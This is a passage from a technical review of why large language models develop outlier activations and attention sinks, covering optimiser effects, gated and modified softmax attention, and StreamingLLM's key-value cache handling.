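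Models trained on data other than text give mixed support to the word-frequency explanation. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and point to their vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. They did find outliers in a vision transformer, where zeroing two channels lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Its inputs are image patches, which do not come from a fixed vocabulary with common and rare entries. Word frequency can therefore contribute to outliers in text models, but something else must produce them in the vision model.

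### Changing the training recipe

All these studies compared existing models or trained small ones. To address the question of scale, Ahmadian and colleagues instead trained models with six billion parameters, close to the supposed phase shift, changing one training setting at a time while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They then rounded each model's weights and activations to eight bits and measured the average relative change in performance on eight tasks.

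The first setting was weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Rounding reduced performance by 0.09% with a decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with a decay of 0.001. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, made rounding more harmful. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, made it less harmful.

The last setting was the number format. Two sixteen-bit formats are common in training: the older fp16, which uses five bits for the exponent, and bf16, which uses eight and so covers a much wider range with less precision. Training in fp16 led to larger rounding losses, which reached 1.73% with a weight decay of 0.01. In an example layer, the rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large for the fp16 model as for the bf16 one. This fits earlier observations that BLOOM-176B, trained in bf16, tolerates rounding much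 better than OPT-175B, trained in fp16.

Finally, they trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with the best settings. The paper reports the effect of rounding the largest model in three places, with a different figure each time: a loss of 0.24%, a loss of 0.26% and a gain of 0.08%. All three are negligible compared with the drop of about 42% that other researchers had measured for OPT-66B on three of the same tasks. A transformer can therefore grow well past 6.7 billion parameters without becoming hard to round, so size alone cannot be the cause of harmful outliers.

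This is strong evidence that scale alone is not enough to cause the problem, but the evidence that the training recipe causes it is weaker. None of the settings came close to reproducing OPT's failure. The worst six-billion-parameter variant lost under 2%, so most of the gap between OPT and these models must come from differences that the experiment did not isolate, or from settings acting together. Size also seemed to play some part, since the researchers moved from models of 410 million parameters to six billion because rounding barely harmed the smaller ones.

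The link to outliers is also indirect. No channel in any variant passed the cut-off of 6 that Dettmers and colleagues use. Ahmadian and colleagues tried several adjusted definitions and found no clear correlation between the number of outlier channels and the harm from rounding. The harm did correlate with the general spread of the activations and the sizes of certain weights. Their experiments show that training settings affect how well a model can be rounded, but not how much of that effect is due to a few extreme channels.

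Earlier work had blamed LayerNorm's gains for amplifying outliers, and the gains did vary twice as much in the fp16 model as in the bf16 one. But in the OPT model with about six billion parameters, every gain is exactly 1.0, so the gains cannot amplify anything, and OPT is the family with the worst outliers. Unequal gains may enlarge outliers in some models, but outliers can occur without them.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 newer models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest activation values. These maximums differed by nearly four orders of magnitude between models of similar size. In the layers chosen for comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B peaked at 167 and Google's Gemma-3-27B at 696,320.

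Within one model family, the peak often varies with size. It rises from 14,208 in Qwen3-1.7B to 17,664 in Qwen3-8B and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B. In the Gemma 2 family it falls from 2,992 at two billion parameters to 1,656 at nine billion, then jumps to 157,696 at 27 billion. The peak also rises over the course of Ling-mini's training, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion.

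Peak activations also vary with architecture. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Its peak is 1,512, about 23 times lower than that of the ordinary Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know why, and the models differ in several ways at once. They recorded single largest values, so their results bear more directly on massive activations than on channels that are large for every token.

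### Why the residual stream should have no preferred channels

None of these factors explains why large values gather in individual channels. A transformer has no obvious reason to prefer them. Suppose that someone rotates every vector in the residual stream by a matrix R, so that each new channel is a mixture of old ones. A block that multiplied the stream H by weights W can use rotated weights instead:

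(H × R) × (R transposed × W) = H × W

The block receives the same result, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. If the weights that write to the stream rotate as well, the whole model computes the same function. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, since it divides by the vector's length and a rotation preserves length. Its gains treat channels separately, but one can multiply them into the weights that follow.

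The rotated model makes the same predictions, but its channels hold different values. With 4,096 channels, a suitable rotation spreads a value of 60 in one channel across all of them at about 0.94 each (60/√4,096). Countless arrangements of a model's weights therefore predict text equally well, and in nearly all of them no channel stands out. Yet training tends to find one of the rare arrangements in which a few channels do. Researchers say that such a model has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have a special status.

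Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally traced this to Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers. Training starts from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

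change = −learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

Every weight thus has its own divisor, and a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, as an example with two weights shows, one for each of two channels. Suppose their gradients are 10 and 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights move by 0.01. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients along them are about 7.00 and 7.14, and Adam again moves by 0.01 along each. In the original axes, this is a different step from the first one.

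| | Change under SGD | Change under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | −0.1 and −0.001 | −0.01 and −0.01 |
| Axes rotated by 45°, result rotated back | −0.1 and −0.001 | −0.014 and 0 |

SGD takes the same step whichever axes describe the problem, but Adam's step depends on the axes because it scales each weight's update separately. If a gradient has unequal, nonzero components for two weights, Adam's first step moves both about equally. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along the first, Adam moves only the first weight. Adam can therefore give the channels a special status that the architecture doesn't.

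The example does not show why a few channels become much larger than the rest. Caples, in a forum comment on these experiments, writes that Adam's separate statistics "somehow" cause features to line up with the channels. He also guesses that the alignment would persist if training began with Adam and switched to SGD, because SGD has no bias for or against alignment and so would not undo it.

### Testing and replacing Adam

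*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* also examines LayerNorm and floating-point rounding, two other parts of training that treat coordinates separately, and rules both out as the reason that activations line up with channels. This is compatible with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that fp16 is harmful, because the number format may make activations more spread out without causing that alignment.

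*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports a more direct test, a small replication in which a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories developed outlier channels within 15 minutes on one processor. Models trained with SGD instead of Adam had no privileged basis. SGD usually trains transformers less well than Adam, so the comparison is most convincing if both models predict text about equally well. Otherwise it would share the weakness of the RoBERTa model without position vectors, which had no outliers but had also learned very little.

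Even if Adam is necessary, it isn't enough to explain outliers as large as those that broke OPT. Ahmadian and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and no channel reached the cut-off of 6. The forum post *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams* also notes that Elhage and colleagues did not present Adam as a full explanation. Adam may cause large values to concentrate in single channels, while the data, the architecture and the other settings determine how large they become.

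If outliers arise because the optimiser scales each coordinate separately, an optimiser can be designed to avoid this. Kaul and colleagues introduced one, OrthoAdam, in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). It rotates the gradients, computes Adam's step on the rotated numbers and rotates the step back, as in the second row of the table above, so individual channels no longer have their own divisors. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) uses Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight matrix as a whole, so rotating the axes only rotates the step. It also replaces the separate gains in each normalisation layer with a single one. He and colleagues study both the normalisation layers and the optimiser's separate scaling of coordinates in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024). *TWEO* (2025) instead adds a penalty on extreme activations to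 the training loss.

An optimiser whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes removes the reason for large values to concentrate in one channel, but it need not remove the large values. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, has a massive activation of 2,622, while its typical values are about 0.2. If that activation were spread evenly over 4,096 channels without changing the vector's length, each channel would hold about 41. A measure that compares channels within the token's vector would find no outlier, but the token's values would still be far larger than its neighbours'. A separate scale for each token would now round the vector well, while a single scale for all tokens would still waste most of its levels.

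The optimiser explains attention sinks even less well. A head's attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, which do not change when the residual stream and the weights are rotated together. A head that sends 80% of its attention to the first token would therefore do the same in the rotated model. Kaul and colleagues accordingly attribute the large activations to Adam and the attention on the first token to softmax. They use OrthoAdam to address the first problem and a modified softmax, whose weights may sum to less than one, to address the second.

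## The view that outliers come from attention heads trying to do nothing

An attention head's weights must sum to one, but a head that puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, after the programming instruction that does nothing. They often describe such heads as "trying" to do nothing, meaning that training favours parameters that leave a token's vector alone when changing it would make predictions worse. According to the no-op hypothesis, outliers are a side effect of concentrating attention so heavily on one token.

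### Attention to the separator in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to separator tokens. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

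The separator directed more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator. This counts against one possible explanation, that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because it would then be expected to attend broadly to the passage.

One specialised attention head, head 10 in layer 8, links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. For words that aren't nouns, it attends mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attending to the separator is a no-op when a head's function does not apply.

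To check this, they measured how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so attending to the separator a little more or less hardly affects the output. This is consistent with a no-op, but gradients measure only the effect of small changes, not what would happen if a head could not attend to the separator at all.

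The separator suits this role because it is in every input and BERT's training never masks it. Full stops and commas, which attract attention in the last layers, are the most common tokens apart from "the". Attention to such common tokens may explain the link that Puccetti and colleagues found between token frequency and outliers.

### From idle heads to growing outliers

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) connected the 2019 study's findings to the size of activations, which that study had not examined. Two years earlier, they had traced BERT's rounding problem to the feed-forward blocks of layers 10 and 11. They now recorded every output of those blocks more than six standard deviations from the mean. Such values occurred in only seven channels, including 308 and 381, the two that *BERT Busters* removed. More than 97% were at separators, full stops and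 commas.

In the heads examined, nearly all the attention went to the same tokens, whose value vectors were small. The heads therefore left most token representations almost unchanged. On some inputs, a head put part of its attention on other tokens and so updated only some of the representations.

The choice of heads is a weak point. Bondarenko and colleagues examined head 3 because channel 180, which had the most outliers, lies in the third block of 64 channels. But every head's query, key and value matrices take all 768 channels as input, so an outlier in channel 180 does not belong to any one head.

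*Quantizable Transformers* reports a pattern similar to BERT's in a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. The outliers were in uninformative patches, often in the background near the image's edge, and a head in the next layer put most of its weight on the same patches. The head's values for those patches were smaller than for others, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Unlike the word-frequency account, the no-op hypothesis extends to images, because it requires only inputs with little information.

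Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that outliers develop in four steps:

1. To leave a token's vector unchanged, a head puts nearly all its weight on a few common, uninformative tokens whose values can be close to zero.
2. Softmax produces such uneven weights only if the scores of those tokens are far above the others.
3. Normalisation shrinks large values before the attention block reads them, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to produce a very large value to create a big enough gap.
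4. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, and the outliers grow for as long as training continues.

These outliers occur at particular tokens, so they resemble massive activations more than channels that are large for every token. The hypothesis does less to explain those channels.

### How large the scores must be

Suppose that a text has 128 tokens, and that one has a score of *s* and the other 127 have a score of zero. The weight on the first is then:

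weight = e^s / (e^s + 127)

| Weight on one token | Score it needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 7.0 |
| 99% | 9.4 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 |
| 99.99% | 14.1 |
| 100% | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the leftover weight requires raising the score by another 2.3 points or so. BERT's heads divide each dot product by 8, the square root of their number of coordinates (64), before applying softmax. A score of 9.4 therefore requires a dot product of about 75.

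The arithmetic also supports the third step. If one channel in a vector of 768 is large and the others have a typical size of one, LayerNorm with all gains at one turns a value of 10 in the large channel into about 9.4, 60 into about 25, and 700 into about 27.7. The output cannot exceed the square root of 768, about 27.7, so as it approaches that limit, small increases after normalisation require enormous increases before it. However, larger gains or larger query and key weights would also separate the scores, and the hypothesis does not explain why training enlarges the activations as well.

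The fourth step is less certain. The sensitivity of a softmax weight to its own score is weight × (1 − weight), which is 0.0099 at a weight of 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. The gradient on the scores therefore never reaches zero, but it becomes about ten times smaller with each row of the table. Adam might offset this by rescaling small gradients. The steady rise in Ling-mini's peak activation over 20 trillion training tokens is consistent with the fourth step but could have other causes.

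### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If outliers arise because doing nothing is expensive, a cheaper way of doing nothing should prevent them. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and then cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

weight = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ at 1 and γ at −0.03, this is 1.03 × softmax − 0.03. A weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and any weight below about 0.029 (0.03/1.03) becomes exactly zero. In a text of 128 tokens, equal scores give each token a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008, which becomes zero, so the head does nothing even though no score is large. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which removes the pressure described in the fourth step.

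The disadvantage of clipping is that a head can no longer attend weakly to many tokens. If it spreads its attention evenly over 40 tokens, each gets 0.025 and all 40 weights become zero. Clark and colleagues found heads with very broad attention in BERT's lower layers, and clipping could disable heads like these.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base with different values of γ and rounded the weights and activations to eight bits. "Largest value" is the largest value in the output of the attention layers.

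| γ | Softmax weights below this become zero | Largest value | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain softmax) | none | 735 | 1,294 |
| −0.003 | 0.003 | 688 | 636 |
| −0.005 | 0.005 | 407 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 0.010 | 198 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 0.015 | 39 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | 0.024 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| −0.03 | 0.029 | 20 | 4.55 |

The outliers shrink most as the cut-off approaches and passes 0.008, the weight that each token receives under equal attention. Above that point, giving all tokens the same score is enough for a head to do nothing. Clipping at the other end, so that high weights become exactly one, didn't help. With ζ at 1.03 and γ at 0, the largest value was 741 and the rounded perplexity was 1,469. These results are strong evidence for the hypothesis in BERT, because the outliers shrink with the specific change that makes it easier for a head to do nothing.

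Gated attention leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

output = sigmoid(G(x)) × (weighted average of the values)

G is a small learned function of the token's vector, and the sigmoid maps its result to a value between 0 and 1. The simplest version has 65 parameters per head, or 9,360 across BERT-base. To reduce an output to 1%, G has to return about −4.6, which doesn't require any token to score higher than the others.

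Strong outliers remain when the gates start training almost fully open, and the model performs worse when they start almost closed.

A sigmoid, like softmax, never outputs exactly zero. If gates prevent outliers, then a head can avoid them without exact zeros, as long as it has an easy way to get close to zero. This counts against the fourth step of the hypothesis but not the rest.

### Results in eight-bit arithmetic

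The table gives the main results for BERT-base, a 125-million-parameter OPT model and the vision transformer. Kurtosis measures how much rare extremes dominate a set of numbers, and is about 3 for a bell curve.

| Model | Attention | Before rounding | Largest value | Kurtosis | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | Plain | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
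| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M (perplexity) | Plain | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.2 |
| | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.2 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | Plain | 80.8% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.2% |
| | Clipped | 80.9% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.8% |
| | Gated | 81.0% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.8% |

In BERT, both changes nearly eliminate the loss from rounding. The figure of 1,294 varied by about 1,000 between runs, so it is a sign of total failure rather than a precise measurement. Another way of choosing the rounding range for the weights gave plain BERT a perplexity of 6.49, even with six-bit weights, but both changes still did better.

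The other two comparisons are less straightforward. The best OPT runs also used weight decay on LayerNorm's gains, and the best vision runs had an extra LayerNorm after the patches enter the network. The plain models in the table had neither. The appendix to the paper allows a fairer comparison:

| W8A8 result | Plain | Clipped | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, standard recipe | 21.2 | not reported | 16.3 |
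| OPT-125M, with weight decay on gains | 39.5 | 37.2 | 16.0 |
| Vision transformer, standard design | 69.2% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Vision transformer, with extra LayerNorm | 79.6% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

OPT does much worse with clipped softmax than with plain softmax, at 37.2 against 21.2, but the two runs used different weight decay. With the same weight decay, plain softmax does just as badly, so clipping did not cause the damage. It also failed to repair it, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for that failure.

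One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that OPT, unlike BERT, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token has ten weights, so the largest is at least 0.1. The setting behind the 37.2 sets weights to zero only if they are below about 0.023, so at least one weight stays above zero at each of the first 43 positions. A head can do nothing there only by attending to a token with a near-zero value. Gates do not have this limitation, and they worked in OPT.

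Either change improves the standard vision transformer by about ten points, but improves the version with an extra LayerNorm by only 0.2 points. That LayerNorm lowers the largest value from 359 to 81 without changing softmax. Ahmadian and colleagues also obtained models that round well by changing only the training settings. The sum-to-one constraint can therefore contribute to harmful outliers, but evidently does not make them inevitable.

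Gates helped larger OPT models too, but not enough:

| Model | Attention | Before rounding | Largest value | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Plain | 13.2 | 253 | 37.5 |
| | Gated | 13.0 | 65.4 | 14.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | Plain | 12.1 | 428 | 990 |
| | Gated | 12.2 | 67.2 | 30.0 |

Rounding still more than doubles the perplexity of the gated 1.3-billion-parameter model, but Bondarenko and colleagues expected gates to have the same effect in larger models.

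They also added gates to an already trained OPT-1.3B model. After 4,000 more steps, its largest value was 50.9, compared with 79.3 in a model that continued training without gates. The gated model's training also penalized large feed-forward outputs, so the gates may not account for the whole difference.

### Adding one to the denominator

The programmer Evan Miller proposed a simpler change in a blog post a month after the Qualcomm researchers' paper appeared. In *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), Miller argues that softmax suits a forced choice between alternatives, whereas a head should be able to abstain. He adds 1 to the denominator:

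weight = e^score / (1 + sum of e^scores)

This is equivalent to adding an invisible token whose score and value are always zero. If all the real scores are very negative, the invisible token gets nearly all the attention weight. The ratios between the real tokens' weights do not change.

Miller objected that clipped softmax blocks gradients and that gates add millions of parameters, but in BERT the simplest gates add fewer than 10,000. His own change adds no parameters, but like ordinary softmax it does not give exact zeros. In a text of 128 tokens, every score has to be about −9.4 for the total weight to fall to 1%. Ordinary softmax needs a score equally far from zero to give one token 99% of the attention when the other scores are zero, but Miller's change does not require any token to stand out from the others.

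Miller was "99.44% sure" that the change would solve the outlier problem, but he ran no experiments. Kaul and colleagues tested the same change, under the name softmax-1, both alone and with OrthoAdam. The table gives results for their GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. "First token on top" is the share of cases in which a head gives the first token more weight than any other.

| Softmax | Optimiser | First token on top | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | Kurtosis, other tokens |
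|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 53% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 2% | 1,134 | 968 | 144.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 42% | 4,285 | 433 | 20.2 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 2% | 318 | 262 | 7.3 |

Miller's change almost eliminates the dominance of the first token and reduces the largest value there by 84%. Outliers at the other tokens hardly change, contrary to his prediction. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention on the first token and outlier activations are unrelated. Their results support this for outliers at the other tokens, but the extreme value at the first token clearly depends on softmax.

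They also explain that the first token is the usual target because it is the only one every token can reach in a model where tokens attend only backwards. When they removed this restriction for the first ten tokens, the fifth token became dominant instead. This agrees with the hypothesis, which requires a token that is always available, though not necessarily the first.

Their comparison of optimisers suggests that the remaining outliers come from Adam. A model trained with SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to plain SGD, had a kurtosis of 5.0, against 140 for one trained with Adam. Both models used softmax-1, which lets attention heads do nothing without concentrating their attention. The SGD model trained eight times as long and reached a perplexity of 25.3, against 26.6 for Adam, so its lack of outliers is not a sign that it had learned less.

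Softpick, another replacement for softmax (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025), had a larger effect on activations. It can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and its weights need not sum to one. In models with 340 million parameters, it removed all attention sinks and lowered the kurtosis from 33,510 to 340. These models performed as well as softmax models on standard benchmarks and better after quantization. A kurtosis of 340 is still far above 3, the value for a normal distribution, so some extreme values remain.

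### Gates at 15 billion parameters

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in much larger models at Alibaba. They compared more than 30 variants of two models: a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their preferred gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a separate number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's normalised vector.

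The table gives results for the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens. "Largest activation" is the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On head output, one per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On head output, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
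| On head output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On head output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On head output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The most informative control is in the last row, where the gate cannot go below 0.5 and so cannot switch a head off. This gate still improves perplexity, but attention on the first token and the largest activation both stay close to their original levels. The sink therefore disappears when the gate can close, as the no-op hypothesis predicts, and not merely because the model has extra parameters or a new nonlinear step.

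The results for weaker gates also fit the hypothesis. A head has to do nothing for some tokens but not others, so a gate with the same setting for every input has limited use. Sharing a gate between heads makes it harder to switch off one while another is active. A gate on the values can make the first token's value small, but a head still has to attend to that token to do nothing, and much of the sink remains.

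Qiu and colleagues trained gated models of both designs on 3.5 trillion tokens and report that neither has an attention sink. This largely matches the expectation that gates would keep reducing outliers in larger models trained for longer. Their comparisons cover prediction quality, stability and long texts, so they do not show whether the models work in eight-bit arithmetic. With one scale for a whole matrix, a largest value of 94 would give rounding steps of 0.74, compared with 8.3 for a largest value of 1,053. Even steps of 0.74 are coarse for activations of about one or smaller.

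Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train on one trillion tokens, while the gated version trained normally. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations lead to fewer numerical errors in bf16. They attribute the better predictions instead to the nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications and to gate values that are mostly close to zero.

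*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found little benefit from a gate in a much smaller test. In models with eight softmax layers, the gate lowered the average share of attention on the first position only from 31.6% to 26.1%. Three training runs without a gate varied widely, at 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so this difference is weak evidence either way. Such variation means that a comparison between two single runs can be misleading, although the consistent pattern across the Alibaba variants is harder to attribute to chance.

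### A learned term in released models

OpenAI uses a variant of Miller's change in its two gpt-oss models, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned term in the softmax denominator that allows it to pay no attention to any token:

weight = e^score / (e^b + sum of e^scores)

Miller's version sets b to zero. With 128 scores at zero, a b of about 9.4 leaves only 1% of the weight for all the tokens together. Because this large value is a learned parameter, the head can output almost nothing without needing a large activation.

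This term and a gate are more alike than they look. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding the term is the same as applying ordinary softmax and then multiplying by a sigmoid gate. If Z is the sum of e^scores, then:

e^score / (e^b + Z) = (e^score / Z) × (Z / (e^b + Z))

The first factor is ordinary softmax, and the second equals sigmoid(log Z − b). In the example, log Z is about 4.85 and b about 9.45, so the gate is sigmoid(−4.6), or 1%. The gate opens when the scores are high enough relative to b, and it depends only on those scores. The Alibaba gate uses a separate calculation on the token's vector, so it can close even when a score is high.

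The learned term is especially useful in models that restrict how far back a token can attend. In gpt-oss, every second attention block covers only a window of 128 tokens. For tokens after the first 128, the first token is outside that window, so heads in these blocks cannot use it as a sink.

OpenAI does not report a comparison without the term, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) does. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses the same term. In 39 of its 48 layers, each token can attend only within a 128-token window. Xiaomi tested the design on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens:

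| Benchmark | Full attention in every layer | Mostly windows, no learned term | Mostly windows, learned term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The term improves four of the five scores and leaves the other unchanged, which suggests that heads with a short window benefit from being able to do nothing. Xiaomi compares benchmark scores rather than activation sizes, so the results do not show that the term reduces outliers.

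At least three released models therefore use a learned term of this kind. The results of Kaul and colleagues suggest that these models should put little attention on the first token and have a smaller extreme value there, but should have outlier channels at other tokens unless something else in training prevents them. Researchers can check this directly because the weights of all three models are public.

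## Attention sinks in streaming inference and high-norm tokens in image models

Two groups of researchers, both with members at Meta, came across attention sinks in 2023 while working on problems unrelated to rounding. One group wanted chatbots to continue conversations beyond the length of their training texts, and concluded that models put surplus attention on the first few tokens. The other wanted clean attention maps from image models, and concluded that these models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

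### The key-value cache

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each new token every attention head needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These don't change as the text grows, because no token attends to later ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. In LLaMA-2-7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token at sixteen-bit precision. A text of 4,096 tokens, the longest the model saw in training, takes about two gigabytes.

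Window attention keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache, so memory use stays constant however long the conversation gets. But Xiao and colleagues found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that predictions collapse as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones.

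### What eviction does to one query

Softmax divides each token's e^score by the sum of these values for all tokens in the cache. In a made-up example, a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and divides the rest among four others.

| Token | e^score | Weight before eviction | Weight after eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 40 | 80% | – |
| Second | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| Third | 2.5 | 5% | 25% |
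| Fourth | 1.5 | 3% | 15% |
| Fifth | 1 | 2% | 10% |

The sum falls from 50 to 10 when the first token leaves, so every other weight becomes five times as large. In general:

new weight = old weight / (1 − evicted weight)

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about five times as large. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream before eviction and a hundred times as much afterward. This happens in many heads at once. In all but the two lowest layers of LLaMA-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gives more than half of its attention to the first token, which would receive only 0.02% if attention were spread equally.

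This account explains the collapse well, but eviction also removes whatever the sink's value vector contributed. Keeping the sink's key while setting its value to zero would separate the two effects, but Xiao and colleagues do not report this test. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens harmed the model's predictions more than removing the head's output completely. Both changes remove the sink's value, so the additional harm must come from reading ordinary tokens that the head would normally ignore.

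### How many tokens a model needs, and which

Xiao and colleagues developed StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens permanently, along with a window of recent ones, and needs no further training. They varied the number of first tokens kept while holding the total cache size fixed, and measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books.

| First tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-2-7B |
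|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

The paper recommends keeping the first four tokens and says that one or two do not fully restore performance, but this is true only of LLaMA-2. The other three models recover with a single token. The paper says all four models need several tokens because their training texts had no consistent first token, so they learned to use a few early positions. This explanation doesn't fit the three models that need only one. The damage from removing all the first tokens also varies, from about 50% higher perplexity in Falcon to total failure in LLaMA-2.

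To test whether the content of the first tokens matters, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks. LLaMA-2-13B then had a perplexity of 5.60, close to the original 5.40, so they concluded that position matters more than meaning. Ordinary nouns would have been a slightly stricter test, because line breaks may be unusually good substitutes. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first line break or full stop can carry a massive activation even when it comes later in the text.

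Recomputation provides better evidence for the role of position. This slower method discards the cache at every step and reprocesses the recent tokens as if they were a complete text. Perplexity stays low even though the original first tokens are gone. The oldest token in the window, whatever it is, now comes first and can presumably serve as the sink. StreamingLLM nearly matches the perplexity of recomputation and runs up to 22.2 times as fast.

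The method also has to renumber the tokens. If the cache contains tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 while the model is producing token 9, StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens positions 0 to 7, so the model never handles a distance longer than its cache. With rotary positions, StreamingLLM stores the unrotated keys and rotates them at every step using their current positions.

### Four million tokens, but a short memory

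With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over more than four million tokens in LLaMA-2, Falcon, MPT and Pythia models, including LLaMA-2-70B. Xiao and colleagues also joined questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, into one long stream. On the easier questions, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 91.4% with StreamingLLM, 91.3% when it received each question separately, and 0.1% with plain window attention.

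Keeping the first few tokens in the cache doesn't let a model use text that the cache no longer holds. In a test where each answer appeared some distance before the question, a model with a cache of 2,048 tokens got 75.3% right at a distance of 1,840 tokens and none right at 2,300. Four early tokens also don't preserve the content of the early text. On questions about long stories, LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 with the first four tokens and the 3,496 most recent ones, and 18.2 with the first 1,750 and the 1,750 most recent.

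### Training with a dedicated sink

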